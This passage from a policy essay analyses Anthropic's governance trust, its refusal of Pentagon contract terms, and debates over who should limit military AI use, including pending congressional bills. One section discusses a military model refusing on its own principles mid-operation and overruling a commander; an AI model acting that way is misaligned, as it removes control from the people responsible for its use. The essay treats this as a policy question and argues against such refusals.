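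OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general and its Foundation's control would make it harder for the company to follow xAI. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could refuse to approve a conversion. If a founder promises a public benefit but keeps all the power, the promise is closer to Google's weapons pledge, which executives could withdraw on their own.

### Whether the structures changed the decisions

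A simple comparison gives little evidence that public benefit status determined which companies refused. Of the four leading AI companies that won Pentagon contracts in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were public benefit corporations and Google and xAI were not. Anthropic refused, while the other three accepted, including OpenAI, so the status does not prevent a company from accepting. Microsoft's action in Israel shows that a company without the status can enforce a restriction, even to its own disadvantage.

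Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two public benefit corporations were in different positions. OpenAI's leaders thought they could protect similar limits with filters and cloud hosting, and they negotiated when the Pentagon was about to lose its main supplier. A defender of Anthropic's structure could add that Anthropic's trustees have no money at stake, whereas OpenAI's Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it supervises. But OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms even though its written rule is the stricter one, since its directors are supposed to ignore profit on safety questions.

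Anthropic's trustees may have influenced the refusal through advice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially on AI's risks and its effect on society. How to respond to the Pentagon's demand was clearly such a decision, and Amodei very likely discussed it with at least one of them. Fontaine was an obvious person to ask because he has spent his career in national security policy.

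These contacts are evidence that the trustees had an opportunity to influence Amodei, but not that they did. Judge Lin's findings do not mention the trust, and Amodei had held the same position since the fall of 2025, before the trust had the right to elect a majority. If the trustees agreed with him, their advice would have changed little.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The move may have given management someone who took the mission seriously, but it also meant that a person who was supposed to supervise the company independently went to work for its chief executive. If trustees can expect jobs like this, they have a reason to stay on good terms with management.

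The structure's clearest effect was on who sat on the board. Young companies that have raised billions often have several investor representatives as directors, but Anthropic appears to have had one out of six in February 2026. More investor representatives might have pressed Amodei to compromise when the government threatened the company with losses far larger than the contract. The law also protected directors who agreed with him. But no evidence has emerged that any director wanted to overrule him, so it is impossible to say whether he needed protection from either the board's makeup or the law.

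The structure and the refusal may also have a common cause. Amodei and his co-founders set up the trust because they feared that commercial pressure would push the company away from its purpose. People with that fear are more likely than most to turn down a contract on principle, so they might well have refused even if Anthropic had been an ordinary corporation.

### Control by founders

Anthropic's founders had no special votes in February 2026, which is a problem for the idea that founder control might explain the outcomes better than public benefit law does. The share that gives them 50.1 percent of the vote dates from the public offering in November. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this would be the first time the company's leaders had extra voting power. Anthropic needed its existing shareholders to agree,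 according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

The founders also had other kinds of power. Two of them sat on the board, one was chief executive, and investors had bought their shares knowing what the company stood for. Employees had power too. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman but had to take him back four days later because staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An outside review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety.

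That episode suggests that Anthropic's board could not easily have forced Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms. Even with enough votes, directors might have faced resignations from employees who had joined because of usage limits like these. OpenAI's Foundation would face a similar problem if it tried to cancel a Pentagon contract that Altman wanted to keep.

At all four companies, the outcome matched what the leaders wanted. Amodei refused, Altman made a deal and then improved it, Musk's company accepted, and Google's executives signed over the objections of hundreds of employees. Leaders' control explains why boards and staff did not change these decisions, but not why the decisions differed. For example, Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a majority of the votes at Google's parent company both when Google adopted its weapons pledge and when it dropped it. The differences must come from the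 founders' beliefs and their view of the risks.

The Class F share could matter more in the next dispute. It prevents public investors from punishing Anthropic's directors for a costly refusal, which helps if the founders keep their present views. It would also prevent investors from objecting if the founders dropped the restrictions to win back the Pentagon. Vonk (2026) observes in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic's share structure is designed to remove shareholder oversight, which leaves oversight by governments. In this area, the government is also the customer that wanted the restrictions removed.

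### The case against the trust, and the replies

Critics of the trust object first to its secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and said that Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's rules. The writer loops asked the company to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways. In loops's view, a company with humanity's benefit in its charter owed the public this information.

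The request is reasonable, because nobody can judge how independent the trustees are without knowing who may instruct or remove them. The agreement also lets the company and some large, long-term shareholders enforce the trust. That clause worried an earlier critic, but it may be less of a threat to the trustees' independence than it sounds. A trust for a purpose has no individual beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so someone else needs that right. The clause would matter only if the trustees broke their own rules.

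Accounts of the trust's power also differ. Bilanz reports that it can block important decisions, whereas Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both may be correct. Under the version of the charter that loops read, the company had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to stop the step through the directors they had elected. No known provision requires such a warning before the company signs a contract that loosens usage restrictions.

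Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the mission or made the trustees less independent. Frazier also found nothing explicit in the prospectus about who has the final say on decisions such as releasing a dangerous model. The final say on usage restrictions is also unclear, because executives normally set them and the board may hear about them only when a customer objects.

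Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees listed in the prospectus is known mainly for AI safety research, and Christiano, the only earlier trustee who was, left in 2024. This could be a serious weakness when the board has to decide whether a model is safe to release. It matters less in a dispute like the one with the Pentagon, where Fontaine's knowledge of the military and Bernanke's experience of political pressure would be more useful than expertise in training models.

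The trust has also been slow to use its main power, which is to appoint directors. It left earlier vacancies among its trustees and directors open for long periods, and the seat Kreps gave up in May was still empty in October. The trust loses much of its influence when it leaves board seats empty. Its supporters can reply that a careful search takes time and that a poor choice is hard to undo, but the vacancy left the trust one director short of a majority while Anthropic was fighting the government in two courts and preparing to sell shares to the public.

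Even a strong trust would not protect Anthropic from financial pressure. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments, nearly all of them for computing, fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. They can't vote out its managers, but their contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. No supplier is known to have used these terms to influence a usage restriction. But if a government threatened a large share of Anthropic's revenue, the directors would have to consider whether the company could still pay for computing.

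The trust will probably matter more as the founders leave. Once the Class F share disappears, public shareholders will elect the directors the trust does not choose, and the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders would then need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose the majority. A founder majority would no longer back a refusal, and whether the company kept refusing would depend largely on which directors the trustees chose.

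## Who should set the limits on military use

In most of these disputes, company executives and government officials set the limits in contracts the public could not read. Pentagon officials and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, believe elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them should decide. Anthropic and its supporters defend a supplier's right to refuse to sell its technology for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. Many academics and civil liberties lawyers want legislatures to write the rules.

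### The case for elected officials and commanders

Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a defense secretary, and a court-martial can try an officer for an unlawful attack, but none of them can hold an AI company's chief executive responsible if a battle goes badly because a contract kept a useful tool from the military. The Pentagon's example of a missile two minutes away is persuasive because the commander would bear the consequences of a limit that someone else set.

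AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill, its chief legal affairs officer, objected to a company presenting itself as indispensable to the country and then claiming a right to decide when the country may use its technology (*AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, 2026). She said that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure." AFPI also argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

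The disagreement with Anthropic is narrower than this language suggests. Thayer, who also speaks for AFPI, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. But the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it signed the July 2025 agreement, and only later demanded their removal. AFPI could answer that a restriction that is harmless in a trial may become dangerous once a whole command relies on the model, but that would be a good reason to renegotiate or find another supplier.

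### When the law lags behind the technology

Accountability to voters works poorly when officials decide in secret what the law allows. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology gave several examples in a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). One concerned a law that let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Government lawyers secretly interpreted "relevant" to cover the records of almost every phone call in the United States, and the National Security Agency collected them for nearly a decade.

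Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, which suggests that elected officials can correct surveillance abuses. But it acted only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about the program. People who suspect secret surveillance also struggle to challenge it in court, because they must show that it affected them and the government can withhold the evidence as a state secret.

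The Pentagon's own rules leave similar room for interpretation. The ACLU and CDT point to a 2016 manual that allows defense intelligence staff to collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it. That category includes information the public can buy, which could cover data brokers' records.

The law is less of a problem for weapons, since the law of war already applies to them, but the Pentagon writes and applies its own rules on human judgment. President Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. In his January strategy, Hegseth had written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for its independent weapons testing office by two-thirds, according to the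 Arms Control Association. That makes it harder to rely on the Pentagon's assurance that it tests its weapons.

### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

A customer keeps control of its own decisions when a supplier declines to sell it something. If an engineer refuses to certify a bridge, the highway department can hire another engineer or build a different bridge. The free speech group FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic, though these groups disagree about much else.

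A model's developer has seen it fail in more ways than most customers have. Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin in July that AI models were "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The lawyers were defending the government's distrust of Anthropic, but that opacity is also a reason to listen when a developer warns that its model is not ready for a task.

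Still, developers do not always know best where a model will fail. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) reports that in early tests of Maven, the software identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30 percent. The military knows more than a software company about snow, camouflage and enemy attempts to fool sensors. A supplier's technical knowledge therefore justifies a warning and a demand for realistic tests more easily than it justifies a permanent ban.

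Anthropic's engineers know how well Claude can combine phone records, but that knowledge does little to support a ban on surveillance, because it gives them no special authority on what the Fourth Amendment should protect. The better argument for a ban is that people may refuse to help with something they think is wrong, even if it is legal.

### If the company changes its mind

A company can drop its restrictions as freely as it adopted them. Google's executives deleted their weapons pledge, and Anthropic's restrictions may not outlast its founders, who will eventually leave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) concludes that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient, and gives an example from outside the military. Sam Altman described advertising as a last resort for OpenAI in 2024, and the company announced personalized ads in January 2026.

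New leaders could also add restrictions that Anthropic's current supporters would dislike. For example, a future chief executive might refuse to let the military use Claude to help defend Taiwan because the company wanted to sell in China. Anyone who defends a supplier's right to refuse has to defend it in that case too.

Even companies that keep their restrictions choose whom those restrictions protect. The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report that Anthropic did not object to Claude analyzing information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One part of that law lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners.

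The right to refuse therefore protects a supplier's conscience well, since it can stop the company from contributing to a harmful use. It is unreliable protection for the public, because people who need protection from surveillance can't depend on the views of whoever runs that company.

### Published principles and military models

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The company compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

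Abiri points out that this right of refusal may not extend to the models soldiers use. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledged that some specialized models do not fully fit it. It also told Time that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution." Abiri infers that the published principles do not bind Anthropic's military deployments, where they would matter most. The two restrictions Anthropic defended against the Pentagon came from its contract.

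He adds that the contract could not settle whether AI should help select bombing targets, since the military kept using Claude for that in Iran. Anthropic had never prohibited this use, so the example does not show that the contract failed. It does support his larger point that such a question should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

Abiri's deeper objection is that a detailed corporate document can make open political questions look settled. Anthropic was transparent about its intentions, he argues, but nobody authorized it to decide on the public's behalf. He notes that the company had already invited about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for a model in 2023. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and a model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions while performing equally well on language and reasoning.

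A company could answer that military limits belong in a contract rather than in a model's training. The customer can read a contract, negotiate exceptions and take a dispute to court. The D.C. Circuit majority feared a model refusing on principle in the middle of an operation, and officers might not know it would refuse until they needed the answer. This argument is the best reply to Abiri, because few people who want civilian control of the military would want a model to overrule a commander on its own judgment.

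The company could also say that "wouldn't necessarily" is weaker than Abiri's conclusion. Its military models may have received much of the training based on the constitution. Emil Michael assumed they had when he complained that the document could give Claude a "policy bias". Outsiders can't tell whether he or Abiri is closer to the truth.

Neither answer gives the public much to read. Anthropic could partly fix this, without revealing any operation, by publishing the principles it uses for government models, or at least a list of where they differ from the constitution. The experiment concerned a general chatbot, and principles can differ without conflicting, but it showed that a company can involve the public without making its model worse.

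### The case for legislation

A law on military AI use would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, and it would survive a change of chief executive. Legislators would also have to debate it in public. Rosen, who directs a technology policy program at Oxford, writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that OpenAI, by contrast, negotiated its safeguards in a hurry, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. Rosen argues that contracts cannot replace a public framework for military AI.

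Amos Toh told Hendrix that Congress should decide what level of human judgment is appropriate in the use of force. Kat Duffy said in the same interview that Congress must pass a law protecting Americans' personal data, and that companies opposed to mass surveillance should campaign for it. She noted that such a law would restrict the kind of data these companies have used to build their products.

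American military AI affects foreigners most, but they can't vote in congressional elections. Abiri lists both legislatures and treaties as ways to decide whether AI should identify bombing targets. A treaty could represent more of the people at risk, but the governments with the most advanced weapons would have to agree to it.

### What Congress did in 2026

Before the dispute, Congress had mostly asked the Pentagon for information. Through its annual defense bills, it required a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, yearly reports on autonomous weapons through 2029, and a notice within 30 days whenever officials waive the directive's review (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*). This fits a pattern that the legal scholar Ashley Deeks described at Brookings, in which Congress usually regulates national security to see what the military is doing, or when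 a practice endangers Americans or the country's standing abroad.

Senators proposed stricter rules in 2026. Just Security compared six bills:

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans autonomous killing without human authorization, AI spying on Americans and nuclear launches by AI |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Regulates military AI broadly and sends uncertain outputs to a person for review |
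| HALO Act | Schiff | Gives a human commander the final say and requires testing around realistic numbers of civilians |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Sets design and training standards so that operators understand their weapons |
| RAIDA Act | Coons and Reed | Requires testing and certification of autonomous weapons |
| WARP Act | Kelly and Cotton | Makes the Pentagon study how AI affects troops' skills and judgment |

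Slotkin introduced her bill on March 17, less than three weeks after Hegseth's deadline, and said that Congress was "behind" in limiting military AI (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026)). Her bill comes closest to Anthropic's two restrictions. Gillibrand announced her bill in June without cosponsors but planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill, Defense One (2026) reported. In July, Representatives Beyer and Barrett made a bipartisan proposal to write human oversight of AI weapons into law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

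The Coons and Reed bill got furthest, because Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee included most of it in their draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would require the Pentagon to keep records of how autonomous weapons selected targets and a database of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association found the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

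The House version was looser. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft did not address the directive's existing waiver, so it was unclear whether officials could still use the waiver to skip the review.

On December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a bill negotiated between the two chambers, which both still had to pass. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for autonomous defenses against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. No section heading in those titles refers to general limits on autonomous weapons. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate's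 rules in later titles, where Congress put the previous year's main AI provisions.

Separate bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the sponsors can reintroduce their bills with a better chance of a vote. President Trump could still veto any that pass.

These proposals would do little to protect suppliers from government retaliation. Just Security sorted the Senate bills' safeguards into human control, operator competence, testing, accountability and bans on especially risky uses, all of which concern the Pentagon's own conduct. Schiff's bill would protect whistleblowers, Gizmodo reported, but a company that refuses a contract term needs a different kind of protection. For now it has to rely on the courts, which disagreed about Anthropic.

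### What a law could miss

Most of the bills focus on weapons that act without a person, but the military already uses AI extensively to help people choose targets. In a sworn declaration from June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said xAI's Grok contributed to work in Maven that helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Just Security found that the bills would keep a person in charge but not specify how much time or information that person needs. A law could therefore require human judgment and still let an officer approve a long list of targets after glancing at each.

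Officials can also weaken a law through exceptions. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that national security bills often include waivers. He would rather require Congress to vote before the military deploys the most dangerous systems than let a president waive the rules and report it afterward. That would give legislators real control, but a vote on each system could take too long in a war.

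These gaps weaken the case for leaving everything to Congress, but not the case for asking it to act. Even an imperfect statute would be harder for a defense secretary to rewrite than Directive 3000.09. Congress has done least on surveillance, where banning the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain would protect Americans no matter which company supplied the AI model.

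### Keeping suppliers replaceable

Some of the conflict comes from the Pentagon's dependence on its suppliers. If it could change models in a day, a supplier's refusal would be an inconvenience but hardly a veto. Wei and Shu propose a design that would make switching easier. Commercial models would analyze data and return results in a common format, without issuing commands. Software owned by the state would choose which model to use, check the results against the state's rules and send important decisions to an authorized person. It would also record the model version and prompts, so that officials could investigate a mistake or return to an earlier version.

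One proposal is to ask, before buying each system, whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. The Pentagon would have done badly on that test in February 2026, since it needed about six months to replace Claude. President Trump's June memorandum moved in this direction by giving officials 120 days to update procurement so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors.

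Making models replaceable has drawbacks. The Pentagon would have to test and secure every backup model, and a common format might lose whatever one model does better than the others. Wei and Shu's plan would also give the state control over when models refuse requests, which conflicts with OpenAI's control over its own filters. If a model refused because of its training, the state's software could only send the request to another model.

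A supplier that the military can easily replace could decline a use without endangering an operation, which answers AFPI's best objection. But its refusal would protect the public less, because the military would switch to another model almost immediately. If a society wants no military to use AI in a certain way, it would still need a law.

### What a board would have to do

Directors who accept AFPI's argument would settle their objections before signing. If they could not tolerate every lawful use, they would decline the contract or sell the model only for work where the military could easily replace it. They would warn officials about known failures but would not keep the right to object once commanders depended on the model.

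A board that believes in a supplier's right to refuse could keep its restrictions, but it would need to give a reason for each. If the reason is that the model is unreliable, directors should ask for the test results and decide what improvement would let them lift the ban. If the reason is moral, they should say so and accept that better technology will not remove the objection. In either case, they would want someone to test the wording against emergencies like Michael's before the customer does. They could also require a board vote to loosen a restriction, so that a new chief executive could not drop it alone.

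Directors who want legislatures to decide might sign a contract with limits that expire once Congress passes a law on the subject. They would publish as much of the wording as secrecy rules allow and lobby for the law they want, even if it restricted their own use of data.

These approaches would conflict most sharply if Congress debated fully autonomous weapons and voted to allow them. A board that defers to elected officials would then have little reason to keep a ban. But a board whose engineers had found that the model often misclassified civilians as soldiers could still refuse to sell it for that purpose, because the vote would not have made the model more accurate.
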